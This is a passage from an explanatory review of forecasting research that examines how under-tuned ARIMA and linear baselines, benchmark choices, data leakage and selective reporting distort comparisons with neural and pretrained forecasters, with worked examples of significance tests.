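The paper overstates these results in places. According to its introduction, tuned autoregression "matches or outperforms every open-source time series FM" (foundation model, another name for a pretrained forecaster). But the three pretrained models in the table and a smaller version of TTM all had a lower average RMSE than Auto-AR. The abstract claims only that simple models can match or even outperform the latest pretrained ones. Whether a 2.4% difference counts as a match is partly a matter of judgment, but the larger TTM was also more consistent, with an average rank of 2.2 out of 13 compared with 5.5 for Auto-AR. Auto-AR did best on median improvement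 over AutoARIMA, where it tied for first place with the smaller TTM.

The main comparison also left out some strong competitors to Auto-AR. Toto, a closed-source model at the time, had an RMSE of 0.505 on the six datasets for which it had results, compared with 0.534 for Auto-AR, even though Toto was not trained on the tasks. Much of Toto's lead came from ETTh2, where its squared error at the shortest horizon was 0.093, about a third of Auto-AR's 0.269. LLM4TS also had a slightly lower RMSE than Auto-AR across the six datasets, at 0.526.

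TimesFM's results are unreliable. Its reported RMSE and absolute error are identical on all 28 tasks, so at least one set of figures must be a copying mistake. The published average of 0.574 puts it behind Auto-AR, but that figure may not be an RMSE.

The comparison also puts TimesFM and other pretrained models at a disadvantage, because the baseline is trained on the task and they are not. Xu and colleagues therefore ran a version of Auto-AR limited to the 512 values of history available to those models. It was competitive with the open-source ones at the shorter horizons. However, the pretrained models tested were from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones have larger leads on current leaderboards.

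### DLinear and the 96-step input

DLinear has also been an under-tuned baseline. In *Position*, which argues that long-term forecasting has no champion, Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2025) tested it on the weather data at a horizon of 96 steps. Its squared error was 0.198 with the uniform settings of TSLib, a popular benchmark library, and 0.168 after tuning, a 15% reduction. Earlier papers reported errors of 0.195 or 0.196 with uniform settings and 0.176 after a search for better ones.

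The uniform settings gave every model the last 96 values as input. A 2023 paper had introduced this rule to make the comparison fair, but DLinear's creators had already reported that DLinear underfits with fewer than 336 values. On the weather data, 96 ten-minute steps cover only 16 hours, so the input doesn't include the same time on the previous day, while 336 steps cover more than two days. Brigato and colleagues tuned the learning rate as well as the input length, so the longer input may not account for the whole 15%.

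Giving every model the same settings can favor one method, just as tuning one more than another can. In TSLib's own results, as Brigato and colleagues report them, iTransformer led under uniform settings with an average squared error of 0.342, compared with 0.373 for PatchTST. After a separate search for each model's settings, PatchTST led with 0.305, compared with 0.317 for iTransformer. The search cut PatchTST's error by 18% and iTransformer's by only 7%.

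The best input length can also lie outside the range that researchers usually search. Brigato and colleagues tried lengths from 96 to 512 steps, while the search range for the forecaster in *STeP-TS* (2026) runs from 520 to 720. If a study compared such a model with a baseline restricted to 96 steps, the baseline would have less than a fifth of the model's input history.

On the weather data, the newer models kept their lead after DLinear was tuned. Brigato and colleagues gave all five models in their study the same tuning search, and DLinear still came last. Its average squared error over the four horizons was 0.244, while the best model, TimeXer, had an error of 0.224, about 8% lower.

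### How the tuned models compare across datasets

The weather data are only one of the 14 datasets in the study. Brigato and colleagues allowed each of the five models 40 trials per task, chose the settings with the lowest validation error, and trained the final model three times with different random seeds. DLinear probably got the most thorough search, because the search also covered the number and size of the network's layers, which shouldn't matter for a model with one linear layer.

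With this tuning, DLinear had the lowest or joint lowest average squared error on five datasets and the highest on five others. Its average rank was 3.21 out of 5, while the four newer models had ranks between 2.93 and 3.00. (The count is slightly uncertain because TimeMixer has exactly the same four error figures on two different datasets, which is probably another copying mistake.)

Averaging the errors instead of the ranks makes DLinear look much worse, but a single dataset causes most of the difference. Across all 14 datasets, iTransformer's average squared error was 0.57, 29% lower than DLinear's 0.80. Without MotorImagery, a set of brain recordings on which iTransformer did far better than any other model, its average was 0.48, 6% lower than DLinear's 0.51.

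The choice of horizons had a similar effect. On six of the datasets, Brigato and colleagues left out one of the four horizons at a time. The forecasts stayed the same, but the best model was TimeXer when they left out 96 or 192 steps, iTransformer when they left out 720, and DLinear when they left out 336.

Brigato and colleagues also designed a new model, iPatch, to show how easily a paper could claim a success. iPatch had the best average rank of the six models, 3.07, but a Friedman test found no evidence that the ranks differed by more than chance would explain (p = 0.95). In pairwise comparisons, they considered only iPatch's lead over iTransformer significant, with iPatch ahead on 11 of 14 datasets.

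That doesn't prove that the models are equally good. With 14 datasets, one model must win on about 11 for a test that counts wins to reach a p-value near 0.05, so the test would miss many real but moderate differences. It also ignores the size of each difference, and on MotorImagery iTransformer's error was less than half of DLinear's. The results are better evidence that published rankings are fragile than that a linear model is always enough. The final version of the paper, *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2026), extended the study to eight models and about 5,000 trained networks, and reached the same conclusion about fragile rankings.

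### When more tuning may not help

Researchers sometimes find that tuning makes little difference because they start with methods that are already partly tuned. Sreedhara and Vanschoren (2024), in *Can Time Series Forecasting Be Automated?*, compared AutoGluon with methods from sktime, a Python library for time series, and asked whether tuning could make the sktime methods competitive. They used an automatic version of ARIMA, so the software had chosen the orders before any further tuning. A small effect from further tuning would therefore be weak evidence of how much tuning helps an ARIMA model with arbitrary orders.

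Sreedhara and Vanschoren explain that most AutoGluon presets skip hyperparameter search to save time and reduce overfitting to the validation data. Instead, AutoGluon combines the forecasts of several models with default settings. For a researcher with little validation data, this may be safer than choosing the best model from a long search, given how often overtuning occurs.

Some baselines have weaknesses that tuning ordinary hyperparameters can't fix. *WhatIf-Bench* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) tests how well forecasters predict the effect of outside variables, such as how a pump setting affects the pressure in a water network. Its 37,665 tasks come from simulations of data centers, power grids, road traffic and water networks. The baselines include XGBoost and linear regression with fixed settings, fitted separately to each task's history.

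XGBoost had a skill score of 42.9% relative to a forecast that repeats the last value, and linear regression scored 26.2%. The pretrained forecasters scored between 46.7% and 64.5%, and the best large language model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 72.5%. Ashok and colleagues did not tune the regression models in this comparison because the tasks had no validation data. They also tried variants tuned on the test data, which gives the baselines an unfair advantage.

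Even a substantial gain from tuning would leave XGBoost well behind the leaders. If tuning raised its skill by 8 points, XGBoost would pass one pretrained forecaster, TiRex-2, and match two others, Chronos-2 and TabPFN-3.5. It would still be almost 14 points behind the best pretrained forecaster and more than 20 behind Claude.

The choice of error measure alone makes a difference of similar size. The main score is a quantile loss, and pretrained forecasters are scored on nine quantiles while XGBoost is scored only on its single forecast, treated as the median. This favors the pretrained models because quantiles far from the median usually have a lower loss. On a percentage error that uses only the central forecast, XGBoost's skill stays at 42.9%, but Chronos-2 falls from 50.8% to 42.0%, TabPFN-3.5 from 50.8% to 42.3%, and TiRex-2 from 46.7% to 36.5%. Untuned XGBoost therefore beats these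 three of the seven pretrained forecasters on that measure.

XGBoost's more serious handicap is that it receives no past values of the series and predicts each value only from the outside variables at that moment. No choice of tree depth can replace that missing information, just as no choice of p up to five could give AutoARIMA a daily cycle. Adding lags would change the baseline's design, and Ashok and colleagues deliberately kept the regression models in their simplest form to see how well they could forecast from the outside variables alone.

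Decision trees also extrapolate poorly, because their predictions stay roughly constant beyond the range of the training data. XGBoost had a skill of 65.0% when the future settings repeated ones from the history, but its skill fell to 6.7% when they went beyond the historical range, and TimesFM-3 was 35 points ahead. Tuning is therefore much less likely to erase the advantage of pretrained forecasters on unfamiliar settings than to erase a lead of a few percent on the ETT data.

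### Strongly periodic benchmarks

The success of long autoregressions may say as much about the datasets as about the models. Saqur, Bergmeir and colleagues (2026), in *Seeking SOTA*, argue that the standard datasets for long-term forecasting have such strong and regular cycles that simple models can capture most of what is predictable. They describe such a series as

$$X(t) = P(t) + T(t), \qquad P(t) = P(t + w)$$

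where P is a pattern that repeats every w steps and T is everything else. A linear model that can look back w steps can copy P from the previous cycle, and a more complex model can only do better on T.

Suppose a repeating pattern accounts for 90% of a series' variance, random noise for 9%, and complicated but predictable behavior for the last 1%. On data scaled to a variance of 1, a model that always forecasts the average has a squared error of 1. A linear model that learns only the repeating pattern has an error of 0.10, and the best possible model has an error of 0.09. Accuracy on such a dataset depends mainly on whether a model has learned the pattern. A long autoregression would therefore score nearly as well as the best possible model, and an ARIMA model without a seasonal component would score much worse.

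This fits the results of Xu and colleagues well, but it limits the conclusions we can draw from them. A tuned autoregression that nearly matches TTM on electricity and traffic might do much worse than TTM on series with sudden shifts in level or changing volatility. Saqur and colleagues therefore want benchmarks to include more such series, along with suitable classical baselines.

Their own results can't confirm the argument, because the main table covers only the four ETT datasets. Showing that simple models do worse on less periodic data would require comparing datasets with different amounts of periodicity. Brigato and colleagues checked the related advice to use linear models for data without clear patterns and transformers for data with them. The transformer PatchTST beat the linear model DLinear on both exchange rates, which have no clear pattern, and pedestrian counts, which have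 one. Two datasets are too few to settle the matter, but the results suggest that periodicity alone doesn't determine which kind of model does better.

A simple baseline can also win on data without periodicity, such as exchange rates. Saqur and colleagues describe a series of papers that compared neural networks on exchange rates only with one another, although a naive forecast would have beaten them all. An autoregression with hundreds of lags has no special advantage on exchange rates, so the right baseline depends on the data.

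The paper isn't independent support for Auto-AR either. All 32 of its error figures for plain autoregression and Auto-AR on the ETT data match those of Xu and colleagues to the third decimal, so they must come from the same runs. The table dates Auto-AR to 2008, the year of Hyndman and Khandakar's paper on automatic ARIMA, and leaves out the AutoARIMA results. A reader could easily conclude that ordinary AutoARIMA had matched the pretrained forecasters, when it came last in the original experiment. The table also repeats the doubtful TimesFM figures.

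Saqur and colleagues did rerun some other simple models, with mixed results. For SparseTSF, a forecaster with fewer than 1,000 parameters, they got a squared error of 0.383 on ETTh2 at 720 steps, 25% higher than the 0.307 in the original paper. So the published results for a simple method can also be too good, especially when its creators report them.

For DLinear on the same task, the table lists an error of 0.605 from the original paper, 0.743 from the researchers' own run, and 0.839 from a paper proposing a rival method. A new forecaster with an error of 0.5 would improve on the lowest DLinear figure by 17% and the highest by 40%, but its error would still be higher than Auto-AR's 0.394.

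## How often are baselines under-tuned, and how can a reader tell?

Nobody seems to have counted how often researchers under-tune ARIMA baselines. Reviews of forecasting papers record the models used and their accuracy, but not how researchers chose each model's settings. Audits in other fields come closer to such a count. A close look at one well-known comparison also shows how much a reader can learn from a single paper.

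### Signs of under-tuning

A baseline is under-tuned if its settings came from less search, or a narrower search space, than the method needs to reach its normal accuracy. A paper can't show what accuracy a better search would have reached, so anyone who wants to count under-tuned baselines has to go by signs. Two readers could check these five independently:

| Sign | What the paper can show | What needs the code |
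|---|---|---|
| Orders fixed without a reason | the orders, and any explanation of them | trials that the text leaves out |
| Seasonality omitted | missing (P, D, Q) orders | the seasonal period given to automatic software |
| Search space too narrow for the data | the ranges, if listed | default caps, shortened histories |
| Far smaller tuning budget | the size of each grid | how many models a stepwise search fitted |
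| Tuning not reported | the omission itself | all the settings |

A tenth of the rival's configurations seems a reasonable threshold for "far smaller". By that standard, the hepatitis study tried too few ARIMA candidates, with nine against at least 256 for support vector regression. Even the code may not show how many configurations were tried, because it usually contains only the final run. If researchers tried 60 versions of a network by hand before writing the script, there may be no record of it.

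Papers that don't report their tuning need a separate count. Suppose 30 papers out of 100 show one of the other signs of under-tuning, 20 describe a careful search, and 50 give no details. The share of under-tuned baselines could then be between 30% and 80%, and a reviewer who put those 50 in either group would be guessing.

These signs concern procedure, so a baseline that shows one of them may still be accurate. In *Impact of policy shifts and festival holidays on tuberculosis surveillance*, a study of monthly cases in Southwest China, a plain ARIMA(1,1,1) had a mean absolute error of 8.69 cases in the test year, compared with 9.12 for a seasonal ARIMA and 9.66 for a random forest. The plain model was the most accurate of the four methods compared, even though a reader might have rejected it for its missing seasonal terms. One test year is too short to show that it would remain the most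 accurate.

A tuned baseline can also perform badly. *Meeting Global Health Needs via Infectious Disease Forecasting* reports a mean absolute error of 115.2 for ARIMA across many diseases and regions, compared with 19.0 to 24.2 for the individual machine-learning models. The reported training times include hyperparameter tuning for every model. But the confidence interval for ARIMA runs from 5.2 to 225.2, which suggests that a few series produced very large errors. If ARIMA had an error of 20 on 99 series and 9,540 on one, its average would be 115.2. A median would show whether ARIMA was usually worse or had failed badly on a few series.

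A study that compares three neural networks only with one another has no ARIMA model to tune, and readers can see at once that one is missing. A weak ARIMA baseline is harder to notice because the table has a row labelled "ARIMA" and the comparison looks complete.

### What reviews have counted

In epidemiology, *Application of machine learning in the prediction of COVID-19 daily new cases* reviewed studies from January 2020 to June 2021. Eligible studies had to forecast daily or cumulative cases and report at least one of four accuracy measures, but they did not need to include a baseline. *Computational forecasting using Swedish data in the vaccination phase* started with 2,750 articles and kept six. Its summary table lists each study's model type, calibration method, performance measure and validation, but not its baselines. Six studies would also be too few to estimate how often baselines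 are under-tuned.

*Mind the naive forecast!* (2025) describes missing baselines as the usual problem in finance. It reports that machine-learning studies of volatile financial and economic series mostly compare complex models with one another, whereas studies in other domains also include simple methods. Its abstract doesn't say how many studies lack a simple baseline. There doesn't seem to be a count of under-tuned ARIMA baselines in energy forecasting either.

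The best-known figure on weak baselines comes from physics. McGreivy and Hakim reviewed articles that use machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow (*Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, 2024). Of the 76 articles that claimed their method outperformed a standard numerical method, 60 (79%) had compared it with a weak baseline.

We can't assume a similar rate in forecasting, because a numerical solver for fluid equations and an ARIMA model can be weak for different reasons. The 79% also applies only to articles that claimed a win, and weak baselines make wins more likely. Suppose half of all papers in a field have a weak baseline, and 90% of those claim a win, compared with 40% of the rest. Then 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.20) = 69% of the papers that claim a win would have a weak baseline, compared with 50% of all papers.

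Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) audited 18 neural methods from leading conferences for recommending products or films to users. They could reproduce seven with reasonable effort, and simple methods, once tuned, often beat six of those seven. This audit is the closest parallel to Xu and colleagues' forecasting experiments, which retuned linear baselines, because both tested how a published gain changes when the baseline improves. But it covers only seven methods, and its data and task are very different from those in forecasting.

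### An 84 to 87 percent gap

In *Forecasting Economic and Financial Time Series*, Siami Namin and Siami Namin (2018) reported one of the largest accuracy gaps between ARIMA and a neural network. The network was an LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads a series one step at a time and keeps a running memory of it. They tested both methods on six monthly economic series and six share-price series covering the Nikkei, Nasdaq, Hang Seng, S&P 500 and Dow Jones indexes. They trained both methods on the first 70% of each series and forecast the rest one step ahead. According to the abstract, the LSTM's error rates were 84% to 87% lower than ARIMA's on average.

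Siami Namin and Siami Namin's ARIMA baseline shows most of the signs of under-tuning. They used ARIMA(5,1,0) for all 12 series, with no seasonal terms and no model search, and they included no naive forecast. They write that this model may not be optimal but is "generally a good baseline", and refer to exploratory experiments that they don't describe. They don't say whether the economic data were already free of seasonal patterns, so it is unclear how much the missing seasonal terms mattered.

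Siami Namin and Siami Namin did not tune the LSTM extensively either. It had four units and trained for one epoch, or pass through the training data. They tried up to 100 epochs on each series but found no benefit. They also gave ARIMA an advantage by refitting it after every new value, while the LSTM procedure printed in the paper trains the network once.

The headline for the economic data depends heavily on how they averaged the errors:

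| Economic series | ARIMA, RMSE | LSTM, RMSE | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical care prices | 0.810 | 0.801 | 1% |
| Housing prices | 0.522 | 0.430 | 18% |
| Dollar exchange rate | 1.286 | 0.251 | 80% |
| Food and drink prices | 0.478 | 0.397 | 17% |
| Money stock | 30.231 | 3.170 | 90% |
| Transportation prices | 2.672 | 0.569 | 79% |

The 84% reduction comes from averaging the RMSEs and comparing the two averages. But the money stock is in billions of dollars and the other series are index numbers, so the money stock makes up 84% of ARIMA's total error. Without it, the same calculation gives a 58% reduction. The average of the six separate reductions is 47%.

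On the share indexes, the reductions are all between 84% and 89%, so averaging isn't the problem there. Poor ARIMA orders can't explain the reductions either. ARIMA(5,1,0) becomes a random walk when all five coefficients are zero, and estimating five unnecessary coefficients from a few hundred monthly values should raise the RMSE by only about 1%. ARIMA's error on the S&P 500 was 55.3 points. Over the test period, roughly the last 20 years of data, the index averaged around 1,400 and typically moved by about 4% a month, or 56 points. The baseline was therefore about as accurate as repeating last month's value, which is hard to beat on a share index.

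The LSTM's error of 7.8 points is suspiciously low. If ARIMA's error of 55.3 points is about the size of a typical monthly movement, the LSTM must have predicted 1 − (7.8 / 55.3)² = 98% of the variance in those movements one month ahead. A four-unit network seems very unlikely to do this from past prices alone after one pass through the data.

One possible explanation is that, in the test loop of the printed procedure, the same value serves as both the network's input and the value it has to predict. However, Siami Namin and Siami Namin say that they left out some steps, including the transformation of the data, so the real program may have been correct. A small slip in the omitted steps could also have produced these results. Suppose the index goes from 2,000 to 2,050 and the network predicts a rise of 5. Adding 5 to last month's value gives 2,005, which misses by 45. If the program mistakenly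 adds 5 to the current month's value, it gets 2,055, which misses by only 5. The reported error would then be small for any network that predicts small changes, however little it had learned. That would fit the finding that extra training made no difference, but only the full code could confirm it.

*Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting* (2025) examines another way LSTM studies can leak future data. Researchers sometimes build the input-output pairs before they split the series, which lets later values influence training. The 2018 procedure splits the series first, so this leak seems less likely there.

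The data description also contains errors that a reader can find by checking the dates and counting the months. The share prices supposedly run from January 1985 to August 2018, but the paper is dated March 2018. That period has 404 months, yet the data table lists 811 monthly values for the S&P 500, enough to reach back to 1950. These errors don't directly affect the accuracy figures, but they make the study harder to repeat.

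There doesn't seem to be a published replication. The closest test, in Sitaula and Opitz's *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (2026), didn't include ARIMA. They forecast the S&P 500's daily close and trained each of 24 network configurations 30 times. The naive forecast had an RMSE of 53.16 points. The best LSTM averaged 54.06, and the best network overall, a simpler recurrent one with three layers, averaged 53.97. They had tuned the optimizer, learning rate and batch size on validation data, so under-tuning probably isn't why the networks didn't beat the naive forecast.

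*Mind the naive forecast!* reached a similar result with a wider range of methods, including ARIMA and LSTM. None consistently beat the naive forecast on exchange rates and share prices, though many did on more predictable price indexes. Together, these results make an 87% advantage on share indexes hard to believe. A real gain is more plausible on the economic series, where the 2018 reductions for medical care, housing and food prices were also much smaller.

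### Copied code and reused scores

A baseline can be weak without any intention to mislead. Siami Namin and Siami Namin use ARIMA(5,1,0) as a baseline for the Nikkei and the American money stock, and they cite a tutorial that fits the same model to 36 months of shampoo sales, Machine Learning Mastery's *How to Create an ARIMA Model for Time Series Forecasting in Python*. The tutorial suggests five as a starting value for p because a plot shows autocorrelations that are perhaps significant for the first five lags, although partial autocorrelations are the usual guide. After the forecasts, it adds that the model "could use further tuning".

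Such a baseline can carry over into later papers when they reuse published scores. *A Comparative Analysis of Forecasting Financial Time Series* (Siami-Namini, Tavakoli and Siami Namin, 2019) tested a bidirectional LSTM, which processes the data both forwards and backwards. The paper cites earlier work for its ARIMA scores, and six of the 11 match the 2018 scores apart from rounding. The LSTM scores for those six series are new. On the S&P 500, the LSTM's monthly RMSE fell from 7.8 to 5.7, and on the Hang Seng it rose from 142 to 173, while ARIMA's stayed the same.

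Reusing a baseline's score saves computing time and is fair if the data, the split and the forecasting task are identical. But researchers may keep adjusting the new method while the baseline stays as it was, and any mistake in the original set-up carries over. In the follow-up, the bidirectional LSTM had an RMSE of 0.62 points on the daily S&P 500, 96% below ARIMA's 14.83, which is even less plausible than the 2018 gap. The data table also lists 82,205 daily values for the Dow Jones index, which would take more than 300 years of trading.

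A paper that cites a comparison may omit the remaining details about the baseline. *Using ARIMA to Predict the Expansion of Subscriber Data Consumption* (2024) describes a study in which an LSTM beat ARIMA on all stock market predictions "with an average RMSE of 64 dollars". That figure is apparently the 2018 average of 64.213, which combines errors on Japanese, Hong Kong and American indexes and isn't in dollars. The summary doesn't mention ARIMA's order, so its readers have no reason to suspect the baseline.

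### Rewards for a favorable comparison

Researchers also have an incentive not to look hard for a better baseline. A new method is easier to publish if it wins, and improving ARIMA can only make the win smaller. McGreivy and Hakim found evidence of two biases that make this worse in their field: researchers tend to leave unfavorable results out of their papers, and papers with negative results are less likely to be published. McGreivy and Hakim recommend changing both the incentives and research habits.

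*Are We Winning the Wrong Game?* (Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto, 2026) argues that benchmark tables lead forecasting researchers to claim progress from small reductions in error. In its illustrative table, three recent methods have squared errors of 0.311, 0.312 and 0.312 on one of the transformer datasets, 96 steps ahead. With differences this small, slightly better tuning of any of the three could change their order. The paper doesn't measure how often tuning changes the order, and its main concern is that average error may be the wrong goal.

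Researchers can also produce a favorable table by choosing which datasets to report, even when every method is well tuned. In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (AAAI 2025), Roque, Cerqueira and colleagues showed that by selecting just four datasets, they could present 46% of the methods they compared as the best. There are 210 ways to choose four datasets from ten, so a mediocre method has many chances to come first.

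The 46% is a measure of what selective reporting could achieve, not how often researchers do it. Selective reporting is a different problem from under-tuning, but it can add to it, because a researcher who leaves the baseline at its defaults can also choose to report the datasets on which those defaults work worst. A reader can partly check for selective reporting by seeing whether a paper leaves out datasets that similar papers include.

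Sitaula and Opitz describe three common practices that can make forecasts of the S&P 500 look much better. Smoothing the test data before scoring can lower the RMSE by 10 to 20 points, and reporting the best of many training runs can lower it by another 1 to 3. Leaving out the naive forecast doesn't change the RMSE, but it hides that the model hasn't beaten that forecast. Sitaula and Opitz estimate that together these practices could lower the RMSE from about 55 to about 34.

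### What a significance test can show

The Diebold-Mariano test judges whether one forecaster's lead over another on the same test data could be due to chance. For each date, it takes the difference between the two losses, usually squared errors:

$$d_t = e_{1,t}^2 - e_{2,t}^2, \qquad DM = \frac{\bar d}{\text{standard error of } \bar d}$$

Here e₁ and e₂ are the two forecasters' errors and d̄ is the average difference. If the forecasters are equally accurate on average, DM should be near zero. With plenty of data, a value beyond about ±2 gives a p-value below 0.05. For forecasts several steps ahead, the standard error must account for correlation between neighboring errors, because the forecasts cover overlapping periods.

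In the shop's third year, the one-step naive forecasts had squared errors of 1, 16, 25 and 49, and the seasonal naive forecasts had 4, 1, 9 and 1. Subtracting the seasonal errors from the one-step errors gives −3, 15, 16 and 48. These differences have an average of 19 and a standard error of 10.6, so the Diebold-Mariano statistic is 1.79. With only four values, and a correction for the small sample, the p-value is about 0.17. The seasonal forecast had less than half the mean absolute error, but one year isn't enough to rule out chance.

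Sitaula and Opitz applied the Diebold-Mariano (DM) test to forecasts of the S&P 500 over 966 days. The average forecast of ten LSTMs had an RMSE of 53.90, compared with 53.16 for the naive forecast. The naive forecast's squared error was lower by 79.5 on average (DM = 1.35, p = 0.178). For the average forecast of ten three-layer networks, p was 0.250. Neither average beat the naive forecast, even though Sitaula and Opitz had chosen both network designs by their results on the same test data, which should have favored the networks.

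These p-values don't prove that the networks are as good as the naive forecast. If the average difference and its variability stayed the same, the LSTM comparison would need about 2,000 trading days, or eight years, to reach significance. Reporting only the best run would have been much more misleading than reporting an insignificant difference. Among 180 runs of the single-layer recurrent networks, the best had an RMSE of 52.99, slightly below the naive forecast's, although every configuration's average was well above it. *Movement-Prediction-Adjusted Naïve Forecast* (2024) cites a 2014 study by Moosa and Burns for the view that claims to beat the naive forecast on RMSE often lack rigorous statistical checks.

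The Friedman test, which Brigato and colleagues applied to their forecasters, compares the average ranks of several methods over many datasets. For k methods on N datasets with average ranks R₁ to R_k, the statistic is

$$\chi^2_F = \frac{12N}{k(k+1)}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\Bigl(R_j - \frac{k+1}{2}\Bigr)^2$$

For DLinear and the four newer models in the study, a test on the average ranks gives a statistic of about 0.3, far below the 9.5 needed for significance with five methods. Like a count of wins, the test does not account for the size of each win.

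Neither test can correct for a weak baseline. Suppose a network and a well-tuned ARIMA both have an average squared error of 1.00, but the study uses a poorly tuned ARIMA with an average of 1.10. If the differences in squared error between the network and this baseline are independent and have a standard deviation of 1, then 1,000 forecasts give a DM statistic of about 3.2 and a p-value of 0.002. With 10,000 forecasts, the statistic is about 10. More data strengthens the evidence that the network beats this particular ARIMA, but the network still has no advantage over a well-tuned one.

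A weak baseline can also distort the Friedman test. Suppose two equally good networks each come first on seven of 14 datasets and second on the other seven, while a badly configured ARIMA always comes third. The average ranks are 1.5, 1.5 and 3, the statistic is 21, and the p-value is about 0.00003. A paper could report this as a highly significant difference between the methods, although it comes entirely from the ARIMA model's poor configuration.
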